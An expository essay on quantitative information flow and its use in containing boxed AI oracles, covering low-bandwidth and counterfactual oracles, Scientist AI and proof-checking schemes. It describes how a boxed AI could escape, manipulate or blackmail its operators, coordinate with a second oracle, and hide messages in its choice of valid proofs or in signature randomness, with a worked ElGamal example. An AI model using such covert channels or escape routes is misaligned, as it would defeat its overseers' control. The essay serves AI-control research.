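For mutual information, the last step is the limit on a single answer. For min-entropy leakage, it follows from Smith's result when all secrets are equally likely. Picking queries at random doesn't help the attacker, because it only mixes several fixed plans.

With two possible replies per query, k queries can reveal at most k bits, so identifying one PIN among 10,000 takes at least 14 queries. A system that answered any yes-or-no question about the PIN would come close to this limit, since a thief could halve the candidates with each question and finish in 14. The checker leaks far less. After 100 guesses, when the limit is 100 bits, its min-entropy leakage is 6.66 bits and its mutual information is 0.15 bits.

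Köpf and Basin built the model for side channels such as running time. They simulated arithmetic circuits like those used in decryption. A simple multiplication circuit did extra work for each 1 in the key, so its running time revealed how many 1s there were. In their finite-field circuits, one timing revealed more than that, and a second could reveal the rest of the key. They simulated operands of at most 8 bits and extrapolated to larger ones, because the method has to enumerate every key. Finding the best attack exactly was also too slow, so they had the attacker choose whichever query looked best at each step.

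Randomness in the program slows this kind of attack but doesn't stop it. Boreale modifies Smith's first program so that it draws a random number from 0 to 7 on each run, and outputs the secret only if the secret's remainder when divided by 8 matches the draw. A single run has a one in eight chance of revealing the secret. After 20 runs the chance is about 93%, and with enough runs the leakage approaches all 32 bits. In general, an attacker who keeps repeating the runs can eventually tell apart any two secrets for which the program's outputs have different probabilities.

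### A checker that names the first wrong digit

Now suppose the bank tries to be helpful by having its checker reply with the position of the first wrong digit. There are five possible replies: right, or wrong at the first, second, third or fourth digit. The new partition is finer than the old one because it keeps the "right" cell and divides the "wrong" cell into four.

The thief starts with 0000 and changes the first digit until the reply points to a later position. That takes at most ten guesses. The thief then keeps the first digit and does the same for the second, third and fourth, which makes at most 40 guesses in all. (Working out the last candidate for each digit by elimination brings this down to 37.)

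| | "Right" or "wrong" only | Names the first wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible replies | 2 | 5 |
| Mutual information, first reply | 0.0015 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage, first reply | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Chance of entering the PIN within 3 guesses | 3 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 |
| Average guesses to enter the PIN | about 5,000 | 19 |
| Guesses that always suffice | 10,000 | 40 |

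The gap widens as the PIN gets longer. For an eight-digit PIN, the first checker may need 100 million guesses and the second at most 80, because it lets the thief solve each digit separately. A programmer can create the second checker by accident. If the program compares digits from left to right and stops at the first mismatch, its running time depends on where the mismatch is, even though the screen shows only "wrong".

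How well a query budget protects the PIN depends on the checker. If the bank locks the account after three guesses, a thief is five times as likely to succeed against the helpful checker as against the plain one, but will almost certainly fail against either. If the bank allows 40 guesses, the plain checker reveals the PIN 0.4% of the time and the helpful one always does. So a bank can't set a sensible budget until it knows what each reply reveals.

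### Weighing secrets by their value

Naming the whole secret in one try is only one of the things an adversary might want. In *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (2020), Mário Alvim, Smith and four co-authors set out a general theory, and the chapter *On g-vulnerability* deals with other threats. The central idea is a gain function g(w, x), which gives what the adversary gains from taking action w when the secret is x. The g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best available action:

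Vg(X) = largest, over actions w, of the sum over x of p(x) × g(w, x)

The g-leakage compares this figure before and after the output, usually as the logarithm of the ratio.

Suppose PINs that begin with 0 open managers' accounts, each worth 100 times as much as any other account. A thief with one guess will try a manager's PIN, for an expected gain of 100/10,000, or 0.01. A program that reveals whether the last digit is even doubles the gain to 0.02, because either answer halves the number of possible PINs and still leaves managers' PINs to guess. A program that reveals whether the PIN belongs to a manager raises the gain only to 0.0101. The thief would have guessed a manager's PIN anyway, so the answer changes the guess only when the account is an ordinary one, which is worth much less. Both programs leak 1 bit of min-entropy, but the g-leakage is 1 bit for the first and about 0.014 bits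 for the second.

Gaboardi and Stoughton's university course *Quantitative Information Flow* lists several other gain functions. One models an adversary with several tries by giving credit for any set of guesses that contains the secret. It distinguishes Smith's first program from one that always reveals everything except the last 3 bits, although the two leak about the same amount of min-entropy. With eight tries, an adversary always guesses the secret in the second program, but succeeds against the first only slightly more than one time in eight.

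If the adversary gains 1 for guessing the secret correctly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Mutual information also fits the scheme if the adversary instead assigns a probability to every secret and loses log2(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the true one. The smallest expected loss is the entropy, and mutual information is how much seeing an output reduces that loss on average. Smith's dispute with the earlier consensus was therefore about which adversary to worry about, and an operator has to decide that before choosing a measure.

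### What an AI system may lack

The bank knows the secret is one of 10,000 numbers, can assume they are equally likely, and can read the checker's code. The operators of a boxed AI may have none of these advantages.

Boxed question-answering AI systems may not have a defined secret. A language model might reveal a patient's diagnosis, the instructions its developer gave it, or something nobody thought to list. If the worry is that an oracle will manipulate its reader, the gain function would have to assign a value to whatever the reader might do next.

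The measures also need a prior, meaning the probabilities an adversary gives to the possible secrets beforehand. Even PINs aren't equally likely, since customers often choose memorable ones. *The science of guessing*, which analyses a very large collection of passwords, rejects Shannon entropy as an inappropriate measure for them. Gaboardi and Stoughton show why with a distribution over ten secrets that has a Shannon entropy of about 2.44 bits. One of the secrets has a probability of 50%, but the entropy might suggest only a 2^−2.44, or 18%, chance of guessing correctly. The adversary's beliefs may also be wrong, and Palamidessi and two colleagues at Southampton proposed a version of vulnerability that accounts for this.

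Finally, applying the theory requires knowing how the program behaves. The theory describes a program by a channel matrix, a table giving the probability of each output for each secret, and assumes that the adversary knows the whole table. That assumption is a sensible precaution, because a program can leak through its wording, as the party system did with "Yes" and "Yes, she is". In an example from Alvim's book that Gaboardi and Stoughton reproduce, a malicious program writes a patient's state as "Florida" if the patient has diabetes and "FL" if not.

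Nobody can write out such a table for a language model that accepts any text and may reply with any text. The operators can attack the model themselves and count the successes, but this gives only a minimum, because a better attack might extract more. The theory can also overstate the leakage, because it assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. For example, the measures assign the same leakage to two programs that each hold a secret 1,000-bit prime number. One outputs the prime's square, from which anyone can recover the prime. The other outputs the prime multiplied by another, slightly larger prime, so recovering it requires a very hard factorisation.

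One limit can be calculated without a prior or a channel matrix. Suppose a system has n permitted answers and the adversary's gains are never negative. Without seeing the answer, the adversary could pick one of the n at random and act as if it were the real answer. The pick would be correct one time in n, and the gain would then be the same as with the real answer. Seeing the real answer therefore multiplies the best expected gain by at most n, and seeing k answers multiplies it by at most n^k, whatever the secret is and however the system chooses its replies.

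The condition on gains matters because, without it, a reply can increase the thief's gain by an infinite factor. Suppose a wrong PIN sets off an alarm, and the thief loses as much as a right PIN would gain. Before any reply, the thief's best plan is not to guess, for a gain of zero. Any reply that makes guessing worthwhile raises that gain above zero.

Where the condition holds, 20 yes-or-no answers can multiply an adversary's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^20, or about a million. That limit does not protect a four-digit PIN, but for a random 128-bit encryption key, the adversary's chance is still at most 1 in 2^108.

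## An oracle restricted to a short list of answers

A bank can read the code of its PIN checker, but the operators of an advanced oracle may know little about it beyond which outputs they permit. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for operators in that position. Both are meant for the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and could print at least one text that would eventually lead somebody to release it. If such an oracle may print anything, it will print that text.

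A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a harmful message of its own, because its operators let it choose only from a list of answers they believe to be harmless. A counterfactual oracle could write one but would gain nothing, because it earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Suppose the operators want to know which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week. They give the oracle a list, L, of the 32 names. Its answer carries at most log2(32), or 5, bits, whatever it would like to say. At the end of the week they rank the companies by performance and pay the oracle a reward of

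R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the length of the list and r(o) is the rank of the company it named. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

The reward must also be episodic, meaning the oracle optimizes only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that optimized long-run reward could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless replies. The list limits the information one answer can carry, and the episodic reward is meant to remove any incentive to combine answers.

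The operators can base the oracle's reward on entirely subjective judgement, without a formula. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which of several research projects is most promising, funding its choice along with another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Allowing subjective judgement makes many more questions possible, but it also rewards the oracle for picking projects that merely impress the judges.

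### Questions whose answers affect the outcome

Readers see the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the oracle receives its reward, so the answer can affect the reward. Suppose companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle stayed silent, and investors add 2 percentage points to whichever company it names. A would rise by 7% if named and B by 6%, so either would come first and earn the oracle the full reward. The oracle can therefore use its choice between A and B to send one bit of information about anything. If investors added only half a point, naming B would raise it to 4.5%, still behind A, and only A would earn the full reward.

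Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They add a blank answer to L, which stands for saying nothing, and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = blank) = argmax E(R(o′))

"Argmax" means the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left-hand side is the best answer if the oracle says nothing, and the right-hand side is the best answer when people read it. With the half-point effect, both sides are A. With the 2-point effect, the left is A but the right includes both A and B, so the question fails the condition. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Operators can't test the condition directly, because they never see the same week both with and without the announcement.

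### Splitting one answer between two oracles

Suppose the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the last 5, with each choosing from the same list of 32 harmless messages.

The reader, however, sees a pair of messages. There are 1,024 possible pairs in the set L × L, and the operators have only judged the 32 messages one at a time. The string 1011001110 might get the oracles released even if 10110 and 01110 are each harmless alone. The oracles don't need to communicate to produce it, because each can work out that the other would benefit from the same string. If the operators can't check anything until they have both halves, the first oracle can send 10110 and expect the second to send 01110.

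Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second. An oracle that sends a wrong half loses its reward, and its episode ends before anyone can read the complete message. Checking changes the oracles' incentives, but they can still send the operators 10 bits in total.

Only some questions allow this kind of check. Engineers looking for a fault in a cable with 1,024 segments could ask which of 32 stretches contains it, test that stretch, and then ask which of the 32 segments inside is faulty. If they were looking for a lock's ten-digit binary combination, they could check half an answer only if the lock revealed the position of the first wrong digit, as the helpful PIN checker does.

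### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a number F, such as a company's profit. Usually the operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read its forecast, o. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs. An automatic system hides the forecast from everybody, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

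where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

Suppose F is m on average. The expected score is then g(o) + (m − o) × g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the expected score is highest when o equals m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the oracle the same incentives as a penalty of (F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the average penalty is 4 for a forecast of 6 and 5 for a forecast of 7.

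Since only erased forecasts can earn anything, the best forecast is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. A forecast designed to manipulate its reader earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram. In the diagram, the actual state of the world has no influence on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. The argument requires that the oracle can't predict erasures. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn zero and it would have no reason to be honest.

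The counterfactual oracle's design doesn't limit how much information its answers carry. Operators can ask many questions within one erasure event and add up the scores, and a hundred forecasts with 1,000 possible values each could carry nearly 1,000 bits. This gives the oracle many ways to influence its readers, though it has no incentive to do so if the reward works as intended. If the reward doesn't work, a hostile system can send its readers a large amount of information. The low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to influence its readers, but its short list of answers gives it few ways to do so.

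The scoring also covers only the answer. SilentCal (2018) points out in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* that the scoring doesn't constrain how the oracle arrives at its forecast, so it doesn't stop an oracle from using side channels to escape its box while it is still working.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, as a counterfactual oracle that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so the first earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if people see a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

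As training went on, the network's mean squared error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. More training would not have helped, because the oracle learns to forecast the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast. When a perfect forecast, p, of that profit is published, the actual profit is 1.3p, so the forecast is always too low by 0.3p. Averaged over the 26 companies, that is a squared error of about 19.

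A published forecast q would come true only if q = 0.7p + 0.6q, which gives q = 1.75p. For the company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, q is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to answer 10.5, and would be right because publishing that answer raised the company's profit by 75%.

The network couldn't plan or manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the scoring rule but doesn't test the design against an oracle that tries to escape.

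### Self-fulfilling answers

Each of the 26 companies has just one forecast that comes true when published, but other questions have several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a high probability will bring in money. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. Her question doesn't determine which to report, so an oracle that picks one is choosing her startup's chance of success.

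An ordinary scoring rule doesn't solve this. With a squared-error penalty, the oracle's average penalty is 0.09 whether it announces 0.1 or 0.9, so it has no reason to prefer her success to her failure. Exaggerating can reduce the penalty further. In Heitzig's numerical version of the story, announcing 0 lowers her chance of success to 0.05, which makes the average penalty 0.05. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes-or-no forecasts that keep any departure from honesty as small as the designer likes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition as another way to avoid the problem.

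The counterfactual oracle avoids it by describing a world in which nobody reads the answer. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world, because the founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer. How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because people acted on them. A forecast of what will happen if nobody is warned suits them well.

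Self-fulfilling answers can also return in other ways. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that operators who lose an answer to an erasure will probably reword the question and ask again. The oracle then earns its reward in a world where people did read a very similar answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the designs, suggested instead that the oracle should assume all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very improbable world full of frustrated operators, and he preferred to make erasures rarer. But rarer erasures slow the oracle's learning, because it learns only when an answer is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, collecting 500 graded forecasts takes about 50,000 questions.

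The other route is through a second oracle. Suppose two firms each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but allows for people reading its rival's. If the 26 companies had two such oracles, and investors responded to either in the same way, each would forecast 0.7p plus 60% of the other's figure. The only consistent pair of forecasts is 1.75p from both, which is the same self-fulfilling answer as before. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this requires forecasts about a world where oracles can't exist, and nobody knows how to train a system to make such forecasts.

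Heitzig would let the answer influence the world but take away the oracle's choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single one. Write f(C′) for the chance of success if readers adopt the set C′. The oracle must report the smallest C for which

{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C

C contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of the answer. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists. When the answer must be an interval, it runs from the probability under silence to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would lead to. This holds if higher forecasts never lower the chance of success and readers react to a range no more extremely than to the values inside it. If silence would leave the founder's chance at 0.4, the answer is 0.1 to 0.4. A variant that includes all the self-fulfilling values gives 0.1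 to 0.9, so people still have to decide beforehand which rule to use.

Like the alphabetical rule for naming a driver, this rule leaves an obedient system no choice, but it lets a disobedient one leak more information. To two decimal places, a single probability has 101 possible values and can carry 6.66 bits, while an interval has 5,151 and can carry 12.33. The operators therefore need to apply the rule themselves, outside the oracle, or be able to check the result.

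### Boxed myopic AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) make an episodic reward more trustworthy by running the AI on a computer sealed in a room with a human operator. At each step the AI prints a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps score zero. All the rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before the operator can affect anything outside. The AI is myopic, meaning that it maximizes reward only for the current episode, so gaining power in the outside world would not help it.

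The proposed box keeps the channel to the outside closed until the episode ends. It has a glass chamber inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and explosives that go off if the pressure rises. The operator types by blocking laser beams. Noise added to the supports is supposed to keep the operator from signalling more than a chosen number of bits during the episode. Nothing limits what the operator remembers when the door opens, so after that the design depends entirely on the AI having had no motive to plant a harmful message.

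That motive could come from a mistaken belief. The AI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the AI's experience as well as the true one does. The AI would then expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

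Cohen and colleagues discourage such theories by penalising memory use. A model of the world that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, each extra cell halves the weight. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory if it tracks the effects of the AI's actions outside the room. As preliminary evidence for this, they found that successful game-playing programs tended to use larger networks in larger environments. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of the AI eventually using only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof establishes nothing definite about early episodes, and the AI would have to consider so many models that nobody could run it.

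An AI with no outside goals could still deceive the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers. Cohen and colleagues reply that this failure is survivable, because a team can ask in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal and get better at judging the next one. They take blackmail more seriously. The AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but it could act only through the operator, who could thwart it by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good reply to an open threat, but it is weaker against advice that looks useful, since an operator who never acts on the AI's output has no use for the AI.

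### Short messages and long answers

Nobody knows how short a harmful message can be. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the minimum length and permitting only shorter messages, but they accept that uncertainty may force operators to use a much smaller list than they would like. Where operators can inspect the whole list, that is safer than estimating a length. An operator can read 32 company names, but not all of the about 4 × 10^28 possible 20-character messages in lower-case letters and spaces. Even a short list is harmless only for a particular question, as the example of connecting an oracle to the internet showed.

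A related objection is that useful answers are long. People want computer programs, drug designs and proofs, and a proof can be written correctly in many ways, so the system can choose among them. Armstrong and O'Rourke would break a long answer into parts that the operators can check one by one. A 1,000-character text in the same alphabet would take 951 parts of 5 bits each. The low-bandwidth oracle therefore seems best suited to choosing among options that people have already written down. Boxed myopic AI can give much longer answers, but only by relying on the system's motives for safety.

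### Scientist AI

More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) returns to short answers with a proposed system called Scientist AI, which gives one probability at a time. It is designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that fit the data. Another estimates the probability of a given answer to a question by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that explain the data better. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could make its predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

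*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the questions and answers more exactly. A question is a pair (x, y) of statements, each either true or false, and the answer is the probability that y is true given x. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are valid statements, but "Red is the best color" is not. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the organisation developing the system, explains that contested claims enter the training data only as facts about who said what. An asker can then learn how likely a claim is to be true, rather than get a prediction of what people would say about it.

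The system answers with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, to a precision of B binary digits, or returns "noprediction". There are 2^B − 1 such probabilities, so with the refusal there are 2^B possible outputs, and an answer carries at most B bits. With 8 digits, there are 255 probabilities and one refusal. The system also keeps no memory of earlier questions, as Lampson's first rule requires, but k answers can still carry k × B bits together.

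In theory, the system has no choice about which probability to report, because fixed data and fixed starting assumptions give each question one correct number, with one way to write it. But nobody can calculate that number exactly. If the operators can check an answer of 8 binary digits only to the nearest sixteenth, roughly half of its digits are unchecked. The system can also return the intermediate statements behind its estimate. These make the answer easier to examine, but they are text, so the B-bit limit no longer applies.

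A guardrail, which is the predictor itself or a similar one, estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. An asker who sees "noprediction" may therefore learn that the guardrail rated the answer as dangerous, which they had not asked about.

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people read the predictor's answers, to keep the predictor from acquiring a motive. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and C is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because causing great harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk and nothing in training rewards such underestimates. Whether the bound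 is low depends on that argument, since they set out requirements for a system and have not measured C or R on a working one.

The 2026 design no longer relies on a world without the predictor. It treats publishing an answer as an event with consequences, and looks for a probability q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that the operators' software sets the published answer from outside. The founder's question has three solutions, and other questions may have none. A separate program then chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the smallest-set rule as a replacement for this step. Either way, the choice passes from the predictor to the people who write the rule.

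The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues excludes deliberate misuse and questions designed to trick the system. It also covers only a single predictor. They leave open whether several predictors would remain safe when used together. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles, for example, might not.

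## Asking for a proof: removing the choice among correct answers

Some useful answers are too long to fit on a list of permitted answers but easy for a computer to check. A mathematical proof is the clearest example. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the operators release only proofs that pass the checker, a boxed system can't mislead them about whether a theorem is true, but it can still choose which valid proof to give them.

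If there are k valid proofs, the system's choice among them can carry up to log2(k) bits. Suppose a proof uses ten lemmas (intermediate results) that don't depend on one another. The system can put them in any of 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, so the order alone can carry 21.8 bits. If each lemma has one variable, which the system can name with any of 26 letters, the names can carry another 47 bits. The checker will also accept true but irrelevant lemmas, so the system can add them to carry as much information as the permitted length allows.

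Operators who only want to know whether the theorem is true can leave the proof in the box and read the checker's verdict. Those who want to learn from the proof, or who want some other long answer such as a computer program, have to let the text out.

Current tools for checking AI-written proofs look for errors and cheating, not for hidden messages. *RAIN* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes proofs for Rocq, a widely used proof checker. Its validation step runs Rocq and also rejects any proof in which the agent swapped the theorem for a different one or used a command that skips the proof. These checks don't affect which valid proof the agent gives. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one researcher spent five weeks directing a small group of AI agents, which produced application code, a compiler and a processor design. No human reviewed the proofs, so the agents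 couldn't use them to manipulate a human reader. But the agents also passed checked proofs to one another, and their choice of proof could in principle carry messages that no human would see.

### Subliminal channels in digital signatures

Cryptographers met this problem in the 1980s in work on arms control. One country wants to receive readings from its monitoring equipment inside another. The host country insists on reading every message before it leaves, and the receiving country needs to know that the host hasn't forged it. They agree on a form of encryption that lets the host decrypt messages but not forge them.

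Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how the equipment could cheat through what he called a subliminal channel. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms, and the host's key decrypts both to the same text. The host decrypts the message and concludes that it hides nothing, which Simmons calls technically true. But a receiver who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit from which form arrived, just as an accomplice at the party could learn about Bob from whether the answer was "Yes" or "Yes, she is".

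Digital signatures offered a much larger one. A digital signature is a number, or a pair of numbers, that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, everybody knows a prime p, a base w and the signer's public key v, which is w^u mod p. ("Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.) Only the signer knows u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates

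x = w^r mod p

and finds the y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y), and it is valid if v^x × x^y equals w^m mod p.

Any r that shares no factor with p − 1 works, so a cheating signer can use a secret message as r. An accomplice who knows u can then solve the second equation for r. For a small example, let p = 11, w = 2 and u = 3, and suppose the signer wants to hide the number 9 in a signature on the message 1. Then x is 2^9 mod 11, which is 6, and y is 7, because 3 × 6 + 9 × 7 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. Everyone else sees a valid signature, but the accomplice can use m = 1, x = 6 and y = 7 to find that only r = 9 fits.

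In schemes like this, Simmons found that the hidden channel could carry as much information as the open one. The same trick works in the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, each signature can hide 160 bits for an accomplice who knows the signer's private key. Another method hides only one bit per signature, but the accomplice doesn't need the key.

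A program can also send a hidden message without choosing its random numbers directly. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) analyses a general attack on programs that make random choices. The altered program generates outputs normally, one at a time, applies a secret function to each, and releases the first one for which the function gives the bits to be sent. Hiding b bits takes about 2^b attempts. A system could do this with proofs by reordering lemmas and renaming variables, which keeps the proof correct, until it found a version that encoded its message. Hiding 20 bits would take about a million versions.

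### Signatures with one valid form

Cryptographers can close the channel by using unique signatures, where each message has exactly one valid signature. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* shows that these schemes resist any altered program whose signatures are still valid, because the output has too little randomness to hold a hidden message. The excess was zero for the same reason when the party system had one permitted string per cell.

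*Subversion-resilient signature schemes* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) covers some schemes that allow many valid signatures for the same message. A trusted program called a reverse firewall sits between the signer and the outside world. It uses public information to replace each signature with a random valid one for the same message, which destroys anything hidden in the original.

Another approach is to make the program commit to its random bits before it receives the secret, so it can't use them to encode the secret. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* does this for a program that inspects a supplier's confidential source code and signs a verdict for the customer. This wouldn't stop an oracle from sending a message about its own plans, which it may have had before anyone asked the question.

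A reverse firewall for proofs could rename the variables, sort the lemmas into a fixed order and delete any that the proof doesn't use. But two proofs of the same theorem can rest on different ideas, and edits like these won't turn one into the other.

The operators could instead demand a unique proof, such as the shortest one, with ties broken alphabetically, but a checker can't recognise it. To confirm that a 1,000-bit proof is the shortest, the checker would have to rule out about 2^1,000 shorter strings. Unique signatures avoid this problem because the mathematics behind them guarantees that no other signature will pass.

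### Christiano's yes-or-no questions

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed a way to get that proof from an untrusted system that can find proofs. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle that cares more about its own fate than about harming anyone. The operators harmlessly free the genie if it finds the proof they ask for and destroy it if it doesn't. An AI version would have one button for reward and one for punishment.

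The system gives its proof to the checker, and the operators see only whether the checker accepted it. To prevent signalling by timing, the checker might receive proofs for ten minutes and always report exactly when that time ends. Each report therefore carries at most 1 bit, and the system can't fake a "yes" because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

The operators then ask a series of questions, using a new copy of the system for each. Suppose the shortest proofs of a theorem, written in binary, are 0111 and 1100:

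| Is there a proof that... | Report |
|---|---|
| is 1 bit long? | No |
| is 2 bits long? | No |
| is 3 bits long? | No |
| is 4 bits long? | Yes |
| is 4 bits long and begins with 0? | Yes |
| is 4 bits long and begins with 00? | No |
| is 4 bits long and begins with 010? | No |
| is 4 bits long and begins with 0110? | No |

The proof must be 0111. Finding it took two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to determine the bit's value. The operators worked out the proof from the systems' reports, without any system sending them one. If the reports are right, no other proof could have resulted. A brute-force search for a proof of n bits might have to run the checker on 2^n strings.

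### Isolating one proof with random constraints

At two questions per bit, a proof of a trillion bits would take two trillion questions. Christiano estimated that about 80 would be enough if the operators used random constraints to eliminate all but one of the proofs. The procedure has three stages:

1. The operators find the length of the shortest proof by repeated halving. They ask whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then a quarter or three quarters of a trillion, and so on. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, this takes about 40 questions.
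2. They draw up a long list of random constraints and find out how many, counting from the top of the list, a proof of that length can satisfy at once. The number can't be much larger than the number of bits in the proof, so repeated halving takes about 40 more questions.
3. They ask for a proof that satisfies that many constraints, and this time the checker releases the whole text.

To make a constraint, the operators can toss a coin for each position in the string to decide whether to include it. They then toss once more to decide whether the number of 1s in the included positions must be even or odd. Any particular proof satisfies the constraint with probability ½, so each new constraint eliminates about half of the remaining proofs. In the small example, requiring an even number of 1s in the first two positions eliminates 0111 and leaves 1100.

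Sometimes two proofs will survive until the same constraint eliminates both. The operators can test for this by asking for two different proofs that satisfy all the constraints so far. If the system supplies two, they can start again with new constraints. Christiano left such details to the reader. He noted that the argument adapts a known proof about puzzles with exactly one solution.

The final text may be a trillion bits long, but the system chose none of those bits, because the theorem and the operators' coin tosses determine which proof can pass.

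The scheme assumes that every "no" is sincere, and Christiano later withdrew it in a note saying that it "doesn't work at all".

### Fischer's hashing method

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, used random constraints in a single question. Suppose an untrusted oracle can produce any of a very large number of outputs, and a program can test whether an output is acceptable. Within the set of acceptable outputs, S, is a set of harmful ones, D, perhaps harmful because they do the job and also help the oracle escape. The operators can't tell which outputs are in D.

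They draw a random hash function, h, which assigns each possible output a whole number from 0 to m − 1, and they accept only outputs that pass the test and have h(x) = 0. The function must be "strongly universal", meaning that any two different outputs, x and y, are equally likely to receive any pair of values, a and b:

P(h(x) = a and h(y) = b) = 1/m²

Constraints like Christiano's provide such a function. If the operators draw 40 of them and write 0 for each one an output satisfies and 1 for each one it fails, they get a 40-bit number. This number is zero only if the output satisfies all 40 constraints, and m is 2^40, or about 10^12.

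Fischer proved two claims about the outputs that survive.

**Claim 1.** If D is much smaller than m, probably no harmful output survives.

Each harmful output has a 1 in m chance of hashing to zero. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(a harmful output survives) ≤ |D|/m

where |D| is the number of outputs in D.

**Claim 2.** If S is much larger than m, the number of acceptable outputs that survive is probably close to |S|/m.

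1. For each x in S, let I(x) be 1 if x survives and 0 if it doesn't. The number of survivors, N, is the sum of all the I(x).
2. Each I(x) has a mean of 1/m, so N has a mean of |S|/m. Call this μ.
3. Each I(x) has a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is less than 1/m.
4. Any two of the I(x) are independent, so their variances add up. The variance of N is therefore less than |S|/m, which is μ.
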